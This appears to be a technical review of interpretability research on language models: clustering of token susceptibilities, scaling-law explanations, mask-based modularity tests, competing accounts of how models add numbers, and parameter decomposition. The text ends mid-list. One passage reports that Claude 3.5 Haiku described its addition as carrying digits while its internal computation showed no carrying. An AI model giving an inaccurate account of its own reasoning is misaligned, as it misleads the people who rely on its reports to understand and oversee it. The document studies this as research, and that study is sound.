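In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They linked each token to its nearest neighbours, searched for groups with few links to tokens outside the group, and found 510 clusters. A language model labelled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

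These clusters depend less on the output token than the gradient clusters did. The asterisk falls into different clusters when it means multiplication and when it marks italics. An opening bracket also falls into different clusters in *f*(*x*) and in a list of options that begins with (a), and Gordon and colleagues conclude that the model handles these two uses with different mechanisms. Other clusters group different tokens, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, or the letters h, u, y, o and w as variable names after a multiplication sign.

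Given the paper's own mathematics, a more cautious reading is that the clusters may show which patterns in the data a model has picked up without showing how it divides the work between its parts. The paper shows that two tokens will have similar susceptibilities if they follow their contexts for similar reasons in the training data, and those reasons are similar regardless of the model. The model separates the patterns it has learned to respond to and leaves the others mixed together. Two models that responded to the same patterns through very different circuits, like the two hand-built parity networks, could therefore produce the same clusters.

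The results from larger models fit this reading. The clusters from Pythia-14M remained coherent when Gordon and colleagues used susceptibilities from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which they take as evidence of structure in the data that the larger models also learn. But when they clustered the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 clusters, whereas under the quantization hypothesis a larger model should have more quanta. They suggest that sampling gets harder in larger models and that responses to more patterns may blur the clusters, so the lower count is only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

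They also compared their clusters with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features at a time. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a matching feature in a larger Pythia model. Several such features are usually active on the same token, but a token can belong to only one cluster, so susceptibility clustering has the same difficulty as gradient clustering with tokens that need several skills.

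### Other explanations of scaling

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, offer a rival explanation for power-law scaling, which makes the scaling weaker evidence for quanta (Ziming Liu also co-wrote the original quantization paper). They trained small networks to compress a long list of features into a layer with *m* dimensions and then reconstruct the features. When they discouraged superposition, the networks stored only the most common features. The loss was then proportional to the total frequency of the missing features, which is the same kind of sum as in the quanta derivation.

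When Liu and colleagues encouraged superposition, the networks stored all the features as overlapping vectors. The average squared overlap between many vectors packed into *m* dimensions is about 1/*m*, and the loss fell roughly as 1/*m* for a wide range of feature frequencies. In four families of open language models, the size-dependent part of the loss fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. They conclude that language models are in this second regime, where loss can fall smoothly with size without discrete skills or a power law in how often the model uses them.

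That may go too far, because their evidence from language models concerns the final matrix that turns activations into token scores. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements don't identify what causes the loss to scale in the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues expect the transformer layers to add a separate loss, which they did not study, so quanta could still matter there. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* (Brill, 2024) combines the quanta picture with an older explanation, in which a network approximates a smooth function. In Brill's model, a dataset consists either of many separate clusters with power-law sizes, which behave like quanta, or of one dominant continuous structure.

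The quantization hypothesis has had more success as a source of formulas. The widely used Chinchilla law predicts loss by adding one term for the number of parameters *N* and another for the number of unique training tokens *U*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*U*<sup>β</sup>.

According to this law, extra data lowers the loss of small and large models by the same amount. In the quanta picture it should help large models more, because a small model has no room for additional quanta. Michaud derived how the two limits behave in a 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, write the resulting law as

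*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N* + *B*/*U*<sup>1/(1+α)</sup>)<sup>α</sup>.

They tested it on 20 models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which they trained repeatedly on the same 100 to 400 million tokens. Extra data did help the larger models more. They also tried a variant called SoftQ, with an additional constant for how sharply the limit on size gives way to the limit on data. To test prediction, they fitted each law to the models with up to 300 million tokens and compared its forecasts with the five models trained on 400 million:

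| Law | Fitted constants | Typical error, all 20 models | Typical error, five predicted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The quanta law had half the error of the Chinchilla law and used one fewer constant. This is good evidence that the limits on size and data interact as the theory predicts, at least for small models and repeated data. It is much weaker evidence for quanta, since Xu and colleagues note that another group derived the same limiting behaviour at about the same time under a different name. The fitted values of α are also hard to reconcile with the theory, in which α describes how often text requires each skill. Fitting the quanta law gave an α of 0.14 for Xu and colleagues' own models and 0.50 for another group's models, although both groups trained on text from the same collection.

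## Testing whether subroutines sit in separate subnetworks

Michaud and colleagues did not ablate the weights behind their clusters of predictions. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) ran ablations in *Break It Down*, but for subtasks they chose in advance. They trained networks on tasks that require two subtasks, which they call subroutines, and looked for a subnetwork (a subset of the weights) that performs one subroutine and can be removed without impairing the other.

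A network might solve such a task by computing each subroutine separately and combining the results, which Lepori and colleagues call structural compositionality. Or it might compare each input with templates learned from earlier inputs, without dividing the task. Neural networks have traditionally been seen as template matchers, and some researchers take this as a reason to build explicit symbolic rules into AI systems.

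### Two tasks with two subroutines

In one vision task, the network receives four images, each containing two shapes, and has to pick the odd one out. In three, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The fourth breaks this rule because the shapes don't touch, or neither is inside the other, or both. The task combines two subroutines, one for detecting "inside" and one for detecting "contact". Two similar tasks each pair one of these properties with the number of shapes.

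In one language task, three sentences have a singular subject and a singular verb, such as "the farmer near the parent is old". The fourth has a mismatch, such as "the senator to the side of the parents are young". One subroutine checks whether the subject is singular, and the other checks whether the verb is. The subject is always the second word, so a network can find it without understanding the grammar. That doesn't matter much here, because the experiment is about how the network arranges the two checks, not how it performs each one. A similar task uses pronouns such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to.

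### Learning a mask and inverting it

Lepori and colleagues trained each network on the full task, froze its weights, and then trained a mask on a version of the task that needs only one subroutine. In the version for "inside", the odd image is the one where neither shape is inside the other, whether or not the shapes touch.

Training can't directly adjust switches that are either on or off, so the method multiplies each weight by σ(β*s*). Here *s* is a trainable number for that weight, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training minimises

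loss on the one-subroutine task + λ × (sum of all the multipliers),

where the constant λ sets the strength of the pressure to switch weights off. β rises during training, which pushes every multiplier towards 0 or 1. At the end, weights with a positive *s* stay on and the others go off.

Inverting the mask ablates the subnetwork and keeps everything else. The researchers then gave both the subnetwork and the rest of the network two tests. In both, three images are inside and touching. The odd image in the inside test touches but is not inside, and the odd image in the contact test is inside but does not touch. Guessing gets 25% on either test. The two hypotheses predict different patterns for a mask trained on "inside":

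| If the network uses | The subnetwork should be | The rest of the network should be |
|---|---|---|
| Separate subroutines | Better at inside than at contact | Better at contact than at inside |
| Templates for the whole task | Equally accurate on both | Equally accurate on both |

### Results by architecture

Lepori and colleagues tested ResNet50 (a standard image network), a wider version of it, and BERT-Small (a language transformer with four layers), with three networks for each task. In all 16 combinations of architecture, task and subroutine, the subnetworks were significantly better at their own subroutine. The ablation results were less consistent. The table gives a statistic for whether the rest of the network differed in accuracy between the two tests, where a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level:

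| Vision task | Subroutine ablated | ResNet50 | Wide ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside and contact | Inside | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Inside and contact | Contact | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Inside and number | Inside | 29.2 | 3.0 |
| Inside and number | Number | 21.7 | 2.5 |
| Contact and number | Contact | 40.3 | 297.0 |
| Contact and number | Number | 0.4 | 1.3 |

In BERT-Small, the values were 14.7 for the subject, 1.7 for the verb, 5.6 for the pronoun and 17.8 for the noun it refers to. In total, 8 of the 16 results were significant. The tests are rough because uncertainty estimates from only three networks tend to be too small.

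In the ResNet50s trained on contact and number, ablating the contact subnetwork harmed contact more than number, as expected if the subroutines are separate, but ablating the number subnetwork made no clear difference. Lepori and colleagues conclude that contact occupies a small, separate subnetwork while number is more spread out. Their counts of active weights fit this conclusion poorly. In two of the three networks, the contact masks kept 31% to 42% of the weights they covered, while the number masks kept less than 3%. The number subnetworks may have been too small for their removal to matter, if other weights could do the same job.

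The study provides no evidence about vision transformers because they never reached the 90% accuracy it required on the full task. Pretraining, which means training on a more general task first, made BERT-Small's subnetworks more reliably separate but had no clear effect on ResNet50. This might be because BERT-Small had learned from ordinary text, whereas the image networks had been pretrained only on images from the experiment itself.

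### Whether a mask can create what it finds

Training a mask selects among millions of weights, and this selection can create a solution the network never used. Earlier researchers found subnetworks that perform well inside networks with random weights. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) also uses learned masks, on the basis that the mask itself learns little of the task.

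Lepori and colleagues checked for this by training masks on untrained networks. In untrained ResNet50s, they again found subnetworks that were better at their own subroutine, and the advantage did not differ significantly from that in trained networks for any of the six vision subroutines. The accuracy of a ResNet50 subnetwork is therefore almost no evidence of what the full network had learned.

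Ablation is better evidence because mask training does not reward preserving the other subroutine in the remaining weights. The ablation results differed significantly from those in untrained networks for three of the six ResNet50 subroutines and all four BERT-Small subroutines. For the verb subroutine, though, ablation had no significant effect in the trained networks, so the difference is probably due to the untrained networks showing the opposite pattern. Neither subroutine of the inside-and-contact task, the paper's main example, showed a significant difference. One of the three ResNet50s had not learned that task properly, which made an effect harder to detect.

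This control only partly answers the objection. An untrained ResNet50 can't perform either subroutine, so it was likely to score at chance on both after ablation. A more demanding control would be a trained network whose subroutines are known to be entangled, like the hand-built shared parity network.

The choice of settings also favoured the trained networks. For each subroutine in each trained network, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings for mask training. From the combinations that produced an accurate subnetwork, they chose the one whose ablation results best matched the prediction for separate subroutines, then ran the final test on different data. They reused the chosen settings for the untrained networks without running a new search.

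A further check compared masks within one ResNet50 trained on "inside" and "number". Overlap means the weights in both masks as a fraction of the weights in either. Three masks for "inside" overlapped by at least 0.96 in every layer, so the method found nearly the same weights each time. Three masks for "number" overlapped by 0.13 to 0.52. The weights common to all the "inside" masks and those common to all the "number" masks overlapped by 0.03 to 0.32. The masks kept about 27% and 15% of the weights, and random masks of those sizes would overlap by about 0.11, so low overlap alone does not show that the subnetworks are separate.

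*Circuit Compositions* reports a more encouraging test of learned masks. The researchers wrote programs for four string operations and compiled them into transformer weights, so they knew which neurons mattered, and the masks recovered all of them. However, compiled networks are more neatly organized than trained ones, and in a trained network the masks changed noticeably depending on whether the researchers replaced the missing activations with zero or with an average. A mask that works when all the other weights are switched off may also fail when only some of them are.

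### Learning the same function twice

Three years earlier, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, had used learned masks to test whether networks use different modules for different functions and reuse the same module when they need a function again. A network that reused its modules could learn from less data, because every use of a function would help train the same weights.

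In their simplest test of reuse, a network receives four numbers and has to output *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, both modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits). Each sum has its own input and output neurons. The network could learn one adder and route both pairs of numbers through it. To make this possible in a network without memory, the researchers presented one pair at a time. Its average accuracy over ten runs was:

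| Weights kept | *a* + *b* | *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Mask for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
| All except that mask | 20% | 94% |
| Mask for *c* + *d* | 1% | 100% |
| All except that mask | 92% | 21% |

The 1% scores are weak evidence of separate adders, since each mask can drop the other sum's input and output weights. Inverting the *a* + *b* mask is a better test because it removes everything the network needed for that sum, including any shared adder. The network still got *c* + *d* right 94% of the time, so it had learned addition twice.

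Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks struggle to reuse an adder because of routing. The network must convert both pairs of numbers into the same internal form, and ordinary training doesn't seem to easily find weights that do this. When they trained networks to add or multiply with the same input and output neurons, the two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle. They conclude that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on how similar the functions are.

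They also studied networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They trained masks on commands that left out certain combinations, and the resulting subnetworks failed on those combinations, even though the full network had learned them. They infer that the network uses separate weights for particular combinations instead of general rules. This is weaker evidence than the addition test, because mask training removes any weight that isn't needed for the training examples. In the shared parity network, a mask trained only on subtasks 1 and 2 would remove the gates for subtask 3 and fail on it, although all three subtasks use the same parity neurons.

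Networks sometimes reuse a computation across tasks. In a second paper, *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a small transformer on two arithmetic tasks that both need the remainder of *a* after division by 29. Each task also needs the remainder of a second number that the other task ignores. They trained masks to find the neurons that compute each remainder. Ablating the circuit for the shared remainder reduced accuracy on both tasks to below 4%. Ablating the circuit for task 1's own remainder left 3% accuracy on task 1 and 28% on task 2, while ablating the circuit for task 2's own remainder left 48% on task 1 and 5% on task 2. The separation was therefore real but far from complete. Because *a* arrives at the same position in both tasks, the result is compatible with the idea that sharing depends on where the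 inputs arrive.

The same paper has a better control for language models. In GPT-2 Small, ablating a circuit for whether the subject is singular made the model worse at choosing between "is" and "are". Ablating equally large random sets of neurons outside the circuit did not. The researchers found no such circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium.

### Circuits shared between language tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports that two language tasks share 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, indirect object identification, some heads detect that a name occurs twice. Inhibition heads then steer later "mover" heads away from that name, and the mover heads copy the other one. In the second, the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. The model again detects a repeated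 word and uses mostly the same mover heads to copy the answer, but different heads steer them towards the right colour.

In the colour task, the model was right only 49.6% of the time, and Merullo and colleagues noticed that its inhibition heads were active but not useful. When they forced four heads to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Three were inhibition heads, and the fourth lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. The intervention isn't a practical repair, since the experimenters had to know which colours were wrong. The better evidence for reuse is that the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for the first task. But reuse has limits, since a circuit that other researchers had found for choosing a larger number shares almost nothing with the one for indirect objects.

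The string-editing circuits in *Circuit Compositions* also suggest some reuse. The circuit for copying a string was the smallest and lay largely inside the others. The circuits for repeating a string and for swapping its ends could also copy a string, but the copying circuit couldn't do their tasks. Combining the masks for repeating and reversing a string gave 78% accuracy at copying a string and then adding its last symbol again, which neither circuit could do alone. But combining the reversing and swapping circuits gave only 45% accuracy at reversing, compared with 96% for the reversing circuit alone, and independent modules would not interfere with each other in this way.

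### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work supports the claim that subroutines can occupy separate weights, but suggests that the separation depends on training. Shi and colleagues found compact subnetworks only when training penalised unneeded weights. They scored weights one at a time, which is less likely than learning a mask to create a solution the network didn't already contain. They also connected extracted subnetworks in a new way, without retraining, to carry out a combined calculation that the network had learned. Lepori and colleagues trained their networks without a penalty on unneeded weights, which may be one reason for their mixed results.

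Separation also depends on which parts researchers examine. Saha and colleagues often found clear modules made of directions in vision and language models too. Li and Subramani found task-specific circuits of neurons, but these varied too much between examples of the same task to be stable modules. With one method, the neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up 3.9% of the circuit for any one example, compared with 88.6% for the less specific circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks.

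*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) recommends not assuming that reuse will either succeed or fail in a new setting. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that when researchers prompted a model to do the same task in two ways, 73% of one kind of attention head were the same, and these shared heads produced the same outputs. The model often used different heads for unrelated tasks.

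Different sets of heads can still share a mechanism. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) describes searches for the heads that make a model favour words already in its prompt. The searches found different heads for different kinds of relation between words, but they also repeatedly found a core set of heads that worked across those relations.

A head that two tasks share can do a different job in each. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters a description of which arrows connect the points A, B and C. They asked the models either whether a path led from A through B to C or whether an arrow led straight from A to C. Changing only the instruction changed how strongly the same heads affected later parts of the model. In two of the models, they edited an early activation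 so that the model answered about a different arrow from the one in its instructions, and the same heads then responded to the new arrow. Ablating such a head could damage both tasks even though it carries different information in each.

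## Three accounts of how language models add

Researchers can disagree about how a model divides even a simple task. Between October 2024 and March 2025, three teams published different accounts of how language models add two small numbers. The sum 36 + 59 = 95 shows how they differ. None of the three accounts describes the procedure people learn at school, which is to add the 6 and the 9, write down 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

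### Rough size and last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced the model's MLP layers with a substitute trained to produce similar outputs from up to 30 million features. Only a few hundred features are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name. The researchers then drew attribution graphs for individual prompts, showing how strongly each active feature raised or lowered later features and the final answer.

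The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. On the first, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of digits, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table and favours answers ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. The first path doesn't have to be very accurate, since any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same answer.

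A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), tests this graph on the real model by reversing the sign of chosen features' activations. Reversing the features for the final 6 left the rough path mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, though 6 + 6 would suggest 92. Reversing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. These results are good evidence that the two paths are largely separate, although they don't explain every digit.

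Ameisen and colleagues also explain why the model might need a table. Each feature adds a contribution from each number and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature detected all sums of 5, so that it was active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. These use the same four contributions as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature would also have to be active for at least one of those. A table avoids this problem by adding an intermediate step. But the argument applies to the substitute's features as much as to the model's own neurons, and the researchers accept that their features may not be the simplest way to split up the computation.

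Neither paper gives a figure for how much of Claude's addition the graph explains. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and present the published cases as successes. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku missed about 22% of what the MLP layers produce, by a normalised measure of error. The graphs fill that gap with uninterpretable error terms. They also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model moved information from one token to another.

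### The same parts outside arithmetic

The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts that contain no explicit sums. In one, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. The 6 + 9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes had begun at minute 6. The subtask therefore seems to be finding the last digit of the sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, in any context. A developer who removed it to weaken the model's arithmetic might damage its citations too.

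When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The attribution graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, with no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. So a model can give the right answer and still be wrong about how it divided up the task.

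### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined individual neurons in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In all four models, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, where neurons in the middle and late layers build up the answer. Llama3-8B still did arithmetic correctly when the researchers kept about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages.

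Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern, such as a number that falls in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder or contains a certain digit. Each one adds a little support to a set of possible answers. For 36 + 59, suppose one neuron supports sums from 80 to 110, another supports sums ending in 5, and a third supports sums that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two both support 85, 95 and 105, and of these the third supports only 95. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics because the order in which the rules apply doesn't matter.

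They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic. The matching was fairly lenient, since a neuron needed only a 60% overlap with a pattern, and there were 83 remainder patterns for each operand and for the result. Ablation gives better evidence. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that type should help with by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It lowered accuracy on other problems by less.

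They report that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance. This figure measures how strongly the circuit favours the right answer on problems the model gets right, and the circuit includes every neuron in the MLP layers. The figure therefore shows that they found the right parts of the model, not that heuristics explain 96% of what those parts do. The model's mistakes are also harder to explain. More heuristics applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave slightly less support to the correct answer.

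### Rotation on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They approximated the activations for a number *a* with nine quantities: *a* itself, and

cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle that *a* goes round once every *T* steps. A point that moves round a circle and along a line at the same time traces a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalised helix. They propose that the models add two numbers by adding their angles:

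| Steps per turn | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The model could get the last two digits from the last circle alone if it could read that circle exactly. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The first circle rules those out because they are even. The model also needs the line, because all four circles give the same result for 95 and 195.

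To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number and then inserted the activations for the right one. This raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34. Inserting the helix approximation instead raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. They also found that 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. Replacing those neurons' real inputs with a formula based on the same four periods gave about 75% of the performance.

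The main gap is the rotation itself. Adding angles requires products, as in the identity

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*,

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J computes them. They show that a helix for the two numbers goes in and a helix for the sum comes out, which is weaker than showing how the model adds. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they think it likely that Llama uses a modified method.

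### How far the accounts conflict

Differences between the models studied can't explain all of the disagreement, because the heuristics study and the helix study both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They also used two closely related models, Llama3-8B and Llama3.1-8B. Only the Anthropic teams studied Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Much of the difference is in the level of description. A neuron that reads a position on the ten-step circle responds to every number with a particular last digit, which Nikankin and colleagues would classify as a heuristic. A neuron that reads the hundred-step circle responds to a range of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues similarly describe their two paths as roughly high- and low-precision versions of the rotation method. Some of their important features don't fit that description, though, including features for sums that start with particular digits.

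*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) connects the neurons to the circles in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August, and found that it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they inserted the model's internal result for "6 + 8 =" into other questions about months, the model tended to answer "February".

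The addition depends on 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer. They fall into separate groups for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Setting these 28 to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. Most of this smaller drop was on sums of two large numbers, so the researchers suspect they missed some neurons with long periods.

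Individually, these neurons look like heuristics. One neuron in the period-5 group multiplies two signals. In questions about times of day, the first signal responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. But the group's outputs add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on the five-step circle, which is the result of a rotation. This fills part of the gap that Kantamneni and Tegmark left, at least in Llama. GPT-J's neurons don't multiply two signals this way, and Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may work differently.

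*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) goes further and cites both the heuristics study and the helix study as examples of the same way of representing numbers, on several circles. That overstates the agreement, since Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic features as only part of a more complex mechanism. The two studies also differ on whether the model's method of adding counts as an algorithm. This disagreement is partly about terminology, but it also affects whether we should expect the method to work on numbers the model rarely saw in training.

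### How fine a subtask should be

Two descriptions can both be right if the parts of one are made up of parts of the other. The neurons that Feucht and colleagues describe fall into groups by period, and the groups with short periods correspond roughly to Claude's last-digit path. A division by digit position doesn't fit this pattern, because the hundred-step circle carries information about both the tens and the units.

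In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue that models split addition by digit position, including Llama 3 8B and 70B, which Nikankin and colleagues also studied. They looked for neurons whose activations distinguish between the additions in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units of 347 + 231. They then replaced the units neurons' activations with the same neurons' activations from 261 + 512 = 773. If the model handles each column separately, the answer should change from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, swaps of this kind produced the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In the 70B model, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

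The columns are only partly separate. Swapping the units neurons in Llama 3 8B lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points but raised that of the intended answer by only 31. About 30 points went to numbers that can't be made by combining digits from the two answers. The circuits were also large. On average, 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of them, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5% in the same model. Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons by how well they distinguish inputs, and many of those neurons may have little effect on the answer. The main tests left out sums that require carrying, such as 36 + 59, although the researchers conclude from a further experiment that these sums use the same mechanisms.

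How finely to divide a task also depends on what the division is for. Two parts, the last digit and the rough size, are enough to describe GPT-J's most common mistake. More than 70% of its wrong numbers are exactly 10 too high or too low, so the last digit is right and the rough size is wrong. Changing 1995 to 1998 in a citation requires a much finer part, the feature for one pair of digits. Michaud and colleagues faced a similar choice when deciding how many clusters to make from a model's gradients.

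One reasonable rule is to keep dividing a computation as long as an experimenter can change each part separately and predict the effect. Claude's two paths mostly pass this test, while the digit circuits and the types of heuristic pass it only partly. The heuristics fall short because several types support each answer, so removing one often changes nothing.

### Larger numbers

The three accounts have different implications for larger numbers. A table of last digits works for numbers of any length, but the rough path must come within 5 of the right answer. That allows an error of about 5% for a sum of 95 but only 0.05% for a sum of 10,000. If Claude used just these two paths, it should get the last digit of a large sum right but make mistakes in the middle digits. The case study covers only numbers below 100, so it doesn't test this.

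Heuristics should work only where training has made them strong enough. Nikankin and colleagues tested addition on numbers up to 300 and found that Llama3-8B got 97% right, compared with 30% for Pythia-6.9B and 23% for GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and measured 77% for Pythia-6.9B and 80.5% for GPT-J. Accuracy was lower on the larger numbers, as expected, but Kantamneni and Tegmark also added a prompt instruction that improved their results, so the size of the numbers may not be the only cause.

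The rotation method needs circles with longer periods, or a very precise line, to add three-digit numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test such sums, but they found a sharp break at 100 in how GPT-J represents numbers. They concluded that it represents three-digit numbers in a different space, so the helix they describe probably doesn't extend unchanged to those numbers.

Much longer numbers add a difficulty, because a model has to read them as several tokens and write the answer in pieces. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) reports that models trained on addition were nearly perfect up to the number of digits in their training data, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range but did not remove the collapse. This is evidence that those models had not learned a fully general procedure,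 but it doesn't favour any of the three accounts, since a model that fits any of them could fail in this way.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, examined how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it must work out each carry before it writes the digits that produce it. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates the total value of the columns to the right and then rounds down. For the tens digit of 36 + 59, that value is 15/10 = 1.5, which gives a carry of 1 and a digit of 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. A small error in the estimate would not change the carry here, but it could in 36 + 63 or 36 + 64, where the values are 0.9 and 1.0.

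Qwen's activations did vary smoothly with this value. Its mistakes were typically digits that were off by one, and they were concentrated near the points where the carry changes. The proposal combines dividing the work by digit with roughly estimating size, which the earlier accounts had treated separately. Wen and colleagues also read the column sum and the estimated carry from the model's activations, checked whether its answer agreed with them, and recovered many of the correct digits this way.

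## Splitting a small language model's weights into parts

The three accounts of addition started from different units, such as neurons or the features of a substitute network. Parameter decomposition takes its units from the model's weights. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, and uses training to find a split in which the model needs only a few of them for any given input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first to apply it to all the layers of a language model, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, led the work.

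A substitute network like the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku may compute the same outputs in a different way, and editing it doesn't change the original model. Parts that sum to the model's own weights make editing straightforward, and any combination of them is a network of the same design as the original. Summing to the weights doesn't guarantee that the parts match the original computation, so the method adds further requirements.

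### Rank-one parts

A weight matrix *W* turns the activations *x* that enter a layer into *Wx*. A parameter subcomponent is a matrix of rank one, which means that it is the product of two vectors, *UV*<sup>T</sup>. Applied to *x*, it measures how far *x* points in the direction *V* and writes a proportional amount in the direction *U*. Each subcomponent is therefore a single connection from one direction in the input to one direction in the output. The full matrix is approximately the sum of its subcomponents:

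*W* ≈ *U*<sub>1</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + *U*<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + … = Σ<sub>c</sub> *U*<sub>c</sub>*V*<sub>c</sub><sup>T</sup>.

There are many ways to split a matrix like this. For example, a toy network might compress five inputs into two dimensions, with usually only one input on at a time. Two subcomponents are enough to write the compression matrix, but almost every input would need both. If there are five subcomponents, one for each input, the network usually needs only one at a time. Parameter decomposition favors the split into five. It can handle superposition because it allows a layer to have more subcomponents than dimensions.

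### Two earlier versions

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach as attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered, kept a fixed number of the top parts, and trained them to reproduce the network's output. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks. But each part was as large as the whole network, so 100 parts took as much memory as 100 copies of it. The results also depended heavily on how many parts the researchers chose to keep, and gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a part.

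Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) switched to rank-one parts in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They trained small networks to predict how far each part could be ablated, instead of estimating importance from gradients, and tested the predictions with random ablations. This version also worked on two toy networks that had been too hard for its predecessor. The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition, adds ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible and a new penalty that favours simple parts.

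### The four requirements

Bushnaq and colleagues take for granted that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. They train the subcomponents to meet four requirements at once:

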